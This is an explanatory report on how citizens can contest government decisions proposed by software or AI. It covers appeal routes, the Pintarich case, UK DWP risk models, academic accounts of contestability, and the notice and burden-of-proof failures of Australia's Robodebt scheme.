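# Designing AI-proposed government decisions so that citizens can contest them

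## How AI enters a government decision and how citizens appeal

Governments make a vast number of small decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit and how much, who owes money back, who qualifies for care at home, and who may hold a licence. Officials have used computers in this work for decades, at first mostly to store files and do sums. Software now often produces the answer or the reasons for it, and an official either approves the result or lets it go out unapproved. A government decision is AI-proposed if software produces its outcome or reasons first, whether or not an official then approves them.

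That definition covers both programs that apply a fixed formula and systems that learned from data. Someone who receives a wrong decision has much the same problem in either case, because she must find out what went wrong and then reach someone who can change it. Lawyers' definitions tend to be just as broad. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales (2025) uses "automated decision-making" for both AI and simpler aids, such as a computerised decision tree that leads an official through a case. Australian disclosure rules that start on 10 December 2026 take the same approach. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, they may apply to ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision.

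### An ordinary decision, step by step

A hypothetical benefit pays a single parent up to 900 a month, reduced by 50 for every 100 she earns. The agency first gathers data: her application form, her employer's payroll report and perhaps a bank statement. It uses the data to establish facts, such as her earnings of 400 in May. It then applies the rule to those facts and awards her 700, which is 900 less 200.

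An agency's data can differ from the facts. Suppose April's wages arrived late, so the payroll report shows two payments of 400 in May. If the agency takes the report at face value, it counts her May earnings as 800 and cuts her award to 500. The rule and the arithmetic are correct, but she gets 200 less than she should because nobody asked about the second payment.

Many laws also leave some matters to an official's judgement, which lawyers call discretion. Australian tax law, for example, lets the tax commissioner cancel interest on a late payment where special circumstances make that fair and reasonable, and no formula defines which circumstances are special. Sales explains that an official with this kind of power must look at the individual case and be ready to depart from the usual policy. The last step is the decision letter, which is normally the only part of the process that the claimant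 sees. The time limit for a challenge usually runs from that letter.

### The routes of challenge

An appeal usually starts with internal review, in which another official of the same agency reconsiders the case. It is quick and costs the claimant little. A reviewer who checks the payslips will probably correct the May earnings, but one who only reruns the calculation on the same payroll data will get 500 again.

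In merits review, a body outside the agency, typically a tribunal, may decide the case again and substitute its own decision. A tribunal could find that she earned 400 and set the award at 700. Australia's main federal body for merits review is the Administrative Review Tribunal. Hall & Wilcox's *No hearing?* (2026) reports that parliament passed amendments on 5 February 2026 that let the tribunal decide more cases without an oral hearing. The change matters most to people whose case depends on explaining something odd in the data. A hearing can bring out information that the file lacks, and Sales adds that being listened to by another person is valuable in itself.

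Judicial review is narrower, because a court asks whether the decision was lawful and usually does not decide the case again. In Sales's summary of English law, the court looks for a flaw in the procedure, a decision beyond the limits of the power, or an outcome outside the range of reasonable responses. The claimant with the double payslip may therefore get little help from a court if she complains only that the agency got a fact wrong. The court also ordinarily hears no oral testimony and orders no disclosure of documents, because it relies on the agency's "duty of candour", its obligation to explain all the relevant facts fully. This works tolerably well when an official can explain his own reasoning. When a complex model produced the result, even a candid agency may be unable to explain it fully, and Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence and sometimes cross-examination.

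An ombudsman investigates complaints about an agency's conduct, such as long delays, misleading letters or badly designed software. Ombudsmen can examine a whole practice, whereas a tribunal would look at one case. They can usually recommend a remedy but not impose one.

### Where the software sits

Agencies can use software at any step of the benefit decision, or before it begins, when they choose whose claims to examine. What can go wrong depends a good deal on the kind of software.

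Rule-based software carries out instructions that people wrote. It is well suited to calculating amounts. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, used this kind of software and involved no machine learning. Some rule-based systems also propose the outcome. Australia's aged-care assessment tool, for example, turns an assessor's answers into a level of support. The same inputs always give the same result, so if a programmer mistranslates the law, everyone with the relevant facts gets the same wrong answer. An expert with access to the code can in principle find the faulty line.

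Engineers build a predictive model by giving a learning algorithm many past cases with known results. The algorithm finds patterns in them that it can use to score new cases. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) treats such risk models as a more recent step in public administration than ordinary automation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one on requests for early payments, called advances, from people who cannot wait for their first regular payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), the model dates from 2021 and was still in use in April 2026. In a 2025 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department described it as its only machine-learning model in live service at scale and said it was about three times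 better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances.

That ratio doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to have done nothing wrong, which is what a flagged claimant would most want to know. If it means that flagged cases are three times as likely to be bad as cases overall, then 85 of every 100 flagged people did nothing wrong when the base rate is 5%, but only 10 when it is 30%. Such a score describes people who resemble the claimant, so a model can wrongly flag an honest person even when it is working as designed, and there may be no faulty line for anyone to find.

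A risk score can strongly influence a decision that an official formally makes. Sales gives the example of a Home Office tool whose risk ratings of visa applications significantly affected the outcome.

Language models are the newest of the three. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they can read documents whose contents don't fit a fixed form, such as a doctor's letter or a tenancy agreement. An agency can use one to summarise a file, propose an outcome or draft the reasons. The output can vary between runs, and it can include fluent sentences about facts that appear nowhere in the file.

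An agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that carries out several steps of a case by itself. In the invented example, it might fetch the payroll report, find two payments in May, work out the award and draft the letter. It would also either ask the claimant for a payslip or go on without one. No rule dictates that choice and the letter need not mention it, yet the whole error of 200 depends on it. An appellant could ask a human caseworker what happened at that point, but with an agent she has to rely on whatever log the agency kept.

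Government has moved unevenly along this scale. A 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which Sales cites, found that government bodies did not yet use AI widely, though 70% were piloting and planning to use it.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

All the routes of challenge assume that there is a decision to challenge, which can be unclear when software is involved. The best-known test of this is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved a letter template, not AI.

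Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An authorised officer spoke to both men, then entered some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter". The system generated and sent a letter in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. The officer had not read the letter before it was sent. Pintarich showed it to his bank, took out a loan based on it and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest.

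Pintarich argued that the office had used up its power to cancel interest by sending the letter, so it could not decide again. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the lump sum cleared the whole debt, but he lost two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

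Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines already make decisions in bulk with no human mental input. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Kerr reasoned that an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread has still made a decision, and that the same is true when the letter comes from a template.

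The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerned one power in one tax statute, both sides accepted that using the power required a decision, and nobody challenged the finding that the officer had not considered the interest. An official who reads a proposed outcome and presses "approve" has presumably reached a conclusion, even if with little thought. The difficulty arises when nobody reads the output. Unlike Kerr's test, which relies on things the citizen can see, the majority's test makes the existence of a decision depend on what went on in an official's head. She may learn that only from his testimony years later.

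The letter in this case happened to favour the citizen. If the template had instead produced a demand that no official had considered, the recipient could have used the majority's test to argue that the demand had no legal force. But she might then have been told that there was nothing for a tribunal to review, while the agency went on collecting. Kerr pointed out that legally invalid decisions often keep their practical effect until a court sets them aside.

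Legislators can settle the point in advance. Australia's business names law already treats a computer's decision as the agency's own. Guidance for drafters of federal bills (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025) deals with nominating a human decision-maker for the purposes of administrative law wherever a bill authorises automation. In a later version, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) tells drafters to consider whether merits review covers a decision that an official substitutes for the system's. A bill on the country's disability insurance scheme would go further. Barlow's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, published while the bill was before parliament, reported that it would expressly permit automation where the law calls for discretion or for a state of mind, the element missing in Pintarich's case.

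### Appealing against being selected

Britain is the other hard case. In the DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether a Universal Credit award is correct. In December 2024 a minister told parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select the cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department told the press the model would only help to choose claims and staff would make all the decisions.

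A claimant almost certainly cannot appeal, in the ordinary sense, against being chosen, because selection does not change her entitlement. Under the settled Australian test, which the trial judge quoted in Pintarich's case, a reviewable decision is generally final or operative, and a step towards one ordinarily does not qualify. That test does not bind British courts, and judicial review in England can cover an agency's actions as well as its decisions. A claimant could therefore try to challenge the selection method as unlawful, for example as discriminatory, but this would require a lawsuit about the system, which is much harder than sending back a form within a month.

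If a review lowers a claimant's award, she can appeal. The tribunal will then decide whether the new award is right, and how her claim was selected for review will hardly matter. If the review finds nothing wrong, there is no adverse decision, so people whose claims were correct all along have the least to appeal against, though the review can still be a heavy burden on them. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a claimant whom the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account concerns the effect of reviews on a person, whether an official or a computer system selects the claim.

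The selection of claims for review can also be unfair, even if every decision that follows is correct. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have errors in 5% of claims, and the agency reviews 100 claims from the first group and 200 from the second. On average, it finds 5 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If it corrects them all properly, no appeal would succeed, but the second group repays twice as many debts and undergoes twice as many checks. This is a practical concern, because *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports evidence from the campaigning charity Public Law Project pointing to discrimination by age, disability and nationality in a system that screened advances.

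Legal caution may even lead agencies to use AI at this stage. Sales suggests that, where a statute gives an official discretion, the law may confine AI to an aiding role such as triage, in which the system flags cases for a human to examine more closely. That is the safest use of a model for the agency, but it gives the citizen the least to challenge.

A claimant cannot tell from her own file whether the selection of claims is skewed, because the pattern shows only across many cases, and the department holds those. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud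 investigation". It gave no rates, and the word "directly" means the reply does not rule out a model that picks claims for an accuracy check.

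## What it means for a decision to be contestable

A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it and have it changed if it is wrong. An agency can easily allow challenges without correcting wrong decisions. For example, a single parent might appeal, only for the reviewer to rerun the same payroll data that put her late April wages in May.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that Australia's AI Ethics Framework was the first of its kind to make contestability a core principle, but that there is little guidance on what the principle requires. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposes Australian administrative law as a model because its appeals system has been refined over some 40 years.

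### Explanation, recourse, complaint and oversight

Suppose the decision letter reads, "Your award is 500 because you earned 800 in May." This fully and truthfully explains how the software reached its result, but the result is still wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) separates the question of why the agency made the decision from the question of whether the decision was correct. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes explaining an automated decision from justifying it to the person who receives it.

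Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time. For example, the software might show a claimant that she would receive 700 if her earnings fell by 400. This advice assumes that the present decision is correct. If the decision was based on a clerical error, a claimant who followed the advice would turn down work to make up for that error.

A complaint concerns how the agency behaved. A claimant might win an apology for a rude letter or a long delay while her award stays at 500. Oversight means that officials or auditors supervise the system, whether or not anyone objects to a decision. Auditors might find that late wages distort 3% of awards, but she would not learn from this whether hers is one of them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also distinguishes some of these ideas. Where a machine alone makes a significant decision, Article 22 lists the rights to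 human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision as separate safeguards.

### A design framework and what it leaves open

Designers tend to use "contestable" more broadly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) contrast their own narrow definition with a 2023 framework that Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew from research published between 2016 and 2021. Under that framework, people can intervene in a contestable system at any stage, including while engineers are still building it.

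The framework lists five features of the system itself. Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do alone. For example, an outside body could run a second system that checks each proposal and sends disagreements to a human. Interactive controls let an official correct a proposal or let the claimant add context, such as a payslip. Explanations cover the whole system and the agency's reasons for considering the decision a good one. Requests for human review let the claimant discuss the decision with someone who has the authority to change it. Tools for scrutiny, such as technical documentation and performance figures, let outsiders examine the system apart from any single case.

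Six further elements are practices of the organisation. It sets safeguards before development starts, for instance by assessing the system's likely impact. It invites affected people to argue about how the system should represent them. The framework's term for this is "agonistic", because disagreement is expected to last. The organisation also tests the system during development, monitors it after launch using appeals as one source of warnings, trains users in its limits, and lets outside bodies inspect it.

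An agency could adopt all eleven elements and still not know which appeals to grant, because the framework requires a reviewer who can change a decision but gives no test for when she should. It also does not rank the elements for an agency that cannot afford them all. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a small set of papers, many of them without tested interventions, and that they had not yet tried the framework in practice. In their view, people need not agree on every decision as long as they agree on how to settle disputes. That helps someone designing an appeals office, but a reviewer deciding a single case needs to know what counts as a good argument.

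Other broad accounts have the same gap. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that people also need to know why an organisation built and deployed the system. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, treat recourse as one part of contestability and score systems from 0 to 1 on eight properties, such as traceability and ease of contestation. Their general formula adds weighted terms for explanations, the system and the success rate of the least successful stakeholder. A system can therefore earn points for its explanations even if some people never win a challenge. The success rate is also a doubtful measure, because an agency that decides well should lose few appeals.

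### Three versions of one decision

Algocate, a tool that Henin and Le Métayer described in 2021, was an earlier attempt at a test for individual cases. It uses explicit norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone must first write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. In the benefit example, one norm might tell officials to use the payroll report and another to count wages in the month when they fell due. A programmer would have to decide in advance which norm prevails. Where the law gives officials discretion, no complete list of norms exists.

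Freiesleben and colleagues start instead from the ways a prediction can go wrong. Suppose an agency suspends payments to claimants whom a model rates as likely fraudsters. Let *y* be 1 if a claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The *normatively correct* decision equals *y*, so the agency suspends payment on fraudulent claims and pays honest ones. "Normatively" here means according to the agency's own principle, whether or not that principle is just.

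The agency cannot observe *y*, so it relies on features of the claimant, *x*, such as her income, and accepts some risk of error. It sets a threshold, τ, for the probability of fraud. If *p(x)* is the true probability of fraud among people with her features, the *epistemically correct* decision is to suspend when *p(x)* > τ. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) The agency does not know *p(x)* either, so it uses a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the features on file, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. The *actual* decision is to suspend when *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

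Suppose an agency suspends claimants whose estimated probability of fraud is above 0.60. Among claimants whose true probability is 0.62, 38 of every 100 are honest. Suspending them is epistemically correct, because their probability of fraud is above the threshold, but normatively incorrect, because they are honest. Improving the model would not spare them unless its features or the threshold changed, so in choosing a threshold the agency is partly deciding how many honest people it is prepared to suspend.

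The scheme is simpler for rule-based software. The program that calculates the single parent's award does not estimate a probability, so the award can be wrong only if the agency has the wrong facts or the code misstates the rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for a reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can point to it |
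|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges the person, for example by treating an honest claimant as a fraudster | Relevant evidence that the model never took into account |
| Epistemic | The decision differs from what her true features warrant | Wrong input data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The decision would be wrong for some similar case | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
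| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimate is off for some similar case, though the decision there may be right | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the claimant's own case. Most predictive models make some errors, so an error at a lower level is a reason for a reviewer to investigate further, but not to reverse the decision.

### Why explanations of the model fall short

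A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Two such similar requests should get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about one of them. To contest the decision, the applicant needs the refusal to be the mistake, but the mistake may equally well be the approval of the larger loan.

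In an invented example, an applicant's true probability of repaying is *x*, and the bank lends when the model's score is above 0.50. When *x* is below 0.50, the model mistakenly doubles it. An applicant at 0.20 scores 0.40 and is correctly refused. A similar applicant at 0.26 scores 0.52 and is wrongly given a loan. The counterfactual that the first applicant would have got a loan at 0.26 exposes a real error, but the error is in the second applicant's case.

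LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) varies the inputs slightly and fits a straight line to the resulting scores, which shows whether increasing each input raises or lowers the score. Above 0.50, the invented model computes 2 − 2*x*, so its scores fall when they should rise. LIME would reveal this error at *x* = 0.60. But the score there is 0.80 and the true probability is 0.60, so the bank is right to lend, and it also decides correctly for applicants with similar values of *x*.

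Anchors are conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision in cases near the person's own. An applicant might learn that a long repayment period and a certain account status led to her refusal, while she believes that ample savings should be enough for approval. If she is right, the model must be wrong about some applicants who have ample savings and also meet the anchor's conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this again shows only that there is an error somewhere near her case.

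That conclusion rests on a counterexample in which the rule the person relies on doesn't cover her own case. If a correct and decisive rule does cover her case, any decision against it is wrong for her, and she can prove this without an anchor. This exception matters more in government than in lending, because statutes contain many such rules. A claimant who can show that the law entitles everyone with her earnings to 700 has shown that a lower award is wrong.

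The credit experiment also shows only what can happen, not how often it happens. The model that refused the smaller loan was deliberately overfitted and was 68% accurate, while approving everyone would have been 70% accurate. A better model might produce such oddities less often. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

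### A score of 0.62

One example can show how the three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal differ. An agency suspends payment when a claimant's fraud score exceeds 0.60, and a claimant who scores 0.62 loses her income.

She asks to see her data and finds the agency has recorded the wrong income. With the correct figure, the same model gives 0.41. If the model is sound, people with her true features fall well below the threshold, so the suspension was epistemically incorrect. The agency can resist this argument only by disputing the correction or doubting its own model. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people should see the data used about them and have "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

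Now suppose the income figure was correct. The agency's engineers could have trained many models that perform equally well, because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Two of these models give the claimant 0.55 and 0.48, so neither would have suspended her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites an earlier description of such conflicts as a "crisis of justifiability", since an agency has no factual reason to prefer one model's answer to another's.

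If suspension is the epistemically correct decision for someone with her features, two of the three models are wrong about her, and if it isn't, one is. Either way, at least a third of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of a randomly chosen model of this kind deciding a case wrongly is at least as large as the share of models on the minority side.

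That guaranteed minimum cannot exceed one half, so it cannot by itself show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. An estimate from only three models is also very rough. If an assessor counted only the two alternatives, which agree with each other, the estimated minimum would be zero. Because the theorem assumes correct inputs, the claimant cannot simply add this argument to the one about her income. If the income was wrong, someone must rerun all three models on the corrected figure.

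Models may conflict less often than the theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they found that similarly accurate models agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where models do conflict, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the risk ratings. The same policy would give the claimant 0.48 and restore her payments, but it would also miss some real fraud. However, research cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* found that predictions vary most near the threshold, where a score of 0.62 lies, and that the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. If an official makes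 the final decision, it is also unclear whether disagreement between models would change it. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have generally not tested this.

The remaining ground is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. Suppose the income is correct and all the models agree on about 0.62, largely because of unexplained deposits in the claimant's account. She produces a letter and bank records showing that her sister lent her the money. The score was a fair estimate on the features available, but the agency now knows more. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, and support it with a proof that an ideal predictor with more information makes no more mistakes, on average, than one with less. As stated, the proof counts all mistakes equally,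 which suits a threshold of 0.50. At 0.60, the result holds if a wrongful suspension counts 1.5 times as much as a missed fraud, which is the trade-off this threshold implies.

Overruling evidence comes closest to showing that the agency has misjudged the person herself, but it is also the hardest to handle. The model has no input for a sister's letter, for example, so nobody can calculate a new score. The claimant must persuade a reviewer that the letter matters enough to overrule the score, and the reviewer has to use judgement.

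### Two rival accounts

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence that should overturn a decision from evidence that should trigger a review, and their definition requires only enough for a review. This distinction improves on the formal account. In the fraud example, the corrected income should overturn the suspension, whereas two dissenting models indicate a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review.

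They also see more use in counterfactuals. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white and everything else had been the same, he has grounds to challenge the decision in his own case. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and an organisation with something to hide can choose a harmless one. Testing race and sex separately is also not enough, because a model might change its answer only if the applicant were both white and male. With three forbidden characteristics, there are seven combinations to check.

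A counterfactual can also show someone what outside evidence to bring. Huang and Grote imagine a man whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that he would have been rated differently if he were not vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue by leaving people short of iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. He can now explain why the usual pattern does not fit him. For plain mistakes in the data, Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that showing people their records is better.

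As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. This suits settings where the two sides have opposed interests, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both want the correct decision. But Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions, which leaves out the many government decisions where an official has the final say.

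Stewart proposes giving people rights to evidence. He lists five points at which a challenge can fail: the person gets no explanation, gets one but cannot check it, has evidence but nowhere to take it, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins and sees nothing corrected. Explanation duties address only the first. For the second, he would give people 30 days after an adverse decision to request a test of the model version that produced it, normally with up to 50 queries. If changing an input that should be irrelevant reversed the outcome, the person would have a ground for appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference. The claimant with the score of 0.62 could not run these tests herself, because for fraud detection Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives, to prevent fraudsters from learning how to avoid detection.

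To support the proposal, Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases with a result, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. In four cases, people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

These figures are weak evidence of what access would do for an ordinary appellant. Lawyers often decline cases that they cannot prove, and a strong case may itself lead a court to grant access, as Stewart acknowledges. He coded all the cases alone, and the number without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. He also counted a settlement as a success only if it reached $50,000,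 far more than most benefit disputes are worth. The proposal is better supported by his argument from fairness, that people should be able to test the evidence against them before they lose.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to the formal account is that it measures an agency by the agency's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly set aside challenges to the principle behind a decision and to the level of risk the decision-maker accepts. In government, those challenges often matter most. Robodebt, for example, applied an unlawful rule, so even a flawless calculation under it produced an unlawful debt.

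The fraud example has the same gap. The claimant might argue that 0.60 is too low a threshold for cutting off someone's income. She might also argue that the statute allows suspension only if an official finds that she gave false information, and that a score based on people like her does not count as one. Correcting her data or training more models would not address either argument.

One way to fix the definition is to replace the agency's principle with the law. The normatively correct decision would then be the one the statute, properly interpreted, requires on the true facts. This suits public agencies better than the original, because an agency has only the powers the law gives it, whereas a bank can largely choose its own lending policy. The three kinds of evidence would still count, and a mistake of law would become another ground for reversal.

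The repair loses one advantage of the original. If a claimant relies only on standards that the agency already accepts, the agency cannot reject a well-supported challenge without contradicting itself, and the two may settle the matter themselves. Once the law is the standard, they may disagree about what it requires, and someone independent has to decide. The repair also works badly where a statute gives the official discretion. Several outcomes may then be lawful, so an appellant can show that the official ignored something important without showing that any one result was the correct one.

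## Notice and the burden of proof: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

A claimant cannot contest a decision properly unless she knows that the agency has made a finding against her and why. Notice is the message that tells her this. Even with proper notice, she may find that nobody still has the evidence that would settle the dispute. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must prove the disputed fact and risks losing if it stays unproved.

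An agency that wants to recover a past payment should give notice twice. Before it decides, it should give the person a chance to answer by telling her which fact is in dispute, where it got its figure, what it infers from that figure and what it will do if she doesn't reply. After it decides, it should give her the calculation, the deadline for an appeal and the address to send the appeal to.

Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, failed on both notice and the burden of proof. Robodebt did not use machine learning, and nothing in Michigan's account of the errors suggests that MiDAS did.

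### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid most social security benefits, ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office, usually as one sum for the year. Under the scheme, Human Services compared these sums with the income that people had declared to it while on benefits. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years starting in 2010, and the government later added five more years.

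Human Services already used data matching before Robodebt. Its officers picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, they required the employer to give more detailed pay information. From September 2016, the department sent letters challenging 20,000 people a week, about as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

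According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system then divided the annual income by the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, Human Services inferred that she had under-reported her income and invited her to rebut the inference. If she did not, it demanded repayment.

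Entitlement under the Social Security Act, however, depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, because the benefit existed to support people when they earned little or nothing. An annual total doesn't show which fortnights those were.

### A student's false debt

Suppose a student works full-time for 13 fortnights of the year, earning $1,000 a fortnight, or $13,000 in total. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights, when she claims benefit and correctly declares zero income. In this simplified example, benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150.

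| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income assumed by averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | None, as she drew no benefit | $175 |

The average exceeds $150 by $350, and the $175 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $2,275. In many cases, Human Services also added a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". That would bring the student's bill to $2,502.50.

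The mistake is the assumption that she earned the $13,000 evenly. She has no wrong entry on her file to point to, because her employer did pay her that amount and she did earn nothing while on benefit.

The size of the debt could also depend on the dates in an employer's return. According to the Royal Commission, the system spread income over whatever period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the student's employer had entered only the 13 fortnights she worked, the system would have assigned her $1,000 in each of those and nothing in the rest, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

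Students were especially exposed to this error. The tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a student to work full-time in one half of the tax year and study in the other.

### What she would need to disprove it

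To clear herself, the student has to show that she earned nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit. Employers don't issue payslips for fortnights without work, so she has to prove it indirectly. Her 13 payslips from the other fortnights would be enough, because they add up to the full $13,000 and leave no income for the fortnights on benefit. If she has lost one, $1,000 is unaccounted for, and the remaining payslips can't rule out that she earned it while on benefit.

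A letter from her employer with her start and finish dates would fill the gap. Bank statements for the whole year might also help, but they show her pay after tax and when it arrived, whereas she needs her gross pay and the dates she worked. She then has to match her employer's pay periods to the benefit agency's fortnights, which may begin on different days.

Human Services was asking about periods up to five years earlier, although its own website, at least at the start of the scheme, told people to keep payslips for only six months. The commission found that some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Some recipients did not want to ask an employer they had parted with on bad terms, or to reveal that they had received benefits.

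Recipients who had already supplied evidence could not count on officers to use it. The commission's report (excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*) says a Human Services employee warned in January 2017 that management did not allow officers to check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had provided earlier.

### The letters

Human Services' first letter directed recipients to a website, where they could confirm or correct the employer's name and the income for the stated period. The student would see $13,000 for the year, recognise it as correct and confirm it. The commission found that people who did this had no warning that the department would use their answer to average their income and raise a debt.

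A proper notice would have told her that, unless she gave other information, Human Services would treat her as having earned $500 in each of 13 named fortnights and ask for $2,275. She could then have seen the mistake at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly recommended in April 2017 that the department tell people it would average their income if they entered no details, and that the result might be less accurate.

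The letters were also hard to act on. Officials left out the compliance division's telephone number to force people to respond online. The wording "You need to tell us" implied a legal duty, but the department had not issued the letters under any of its statutory powers to demand information. The department sent the letters to the postal address or online account on its records, although many former benefit recipients had moved or no longer checked the account. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disadvantage, disability or distress left other people unable to respond.

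The later debt notices did not explain the calculation. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme in his chapter *The Automated Welfare State*, in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023). Swedish case officers explained to students how their income had varied over the year and let them correct wrong information immediately.

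### How the burden moved

Under the old procedure, a discrepancy was a reason to investigate, and no debt followed if an officer could not establish that someone had been overpaid. Robodebt treated the discrepancy itself as proof, so a person owed the debt unless they disproved it.

Human Services knew before the launch that many people would fail to respond, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in its 2015 pilots. The commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts, because they would rest on averaging. Averaging proved more common than that. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

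Recipients had 28 days after a debt notice to agree to a repayment plan before the department automatically withheld part of their benefit. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds or send debt collectors. In late 2016, many people first heard of their debt from a collector, after the burden of proof had shifted to them.

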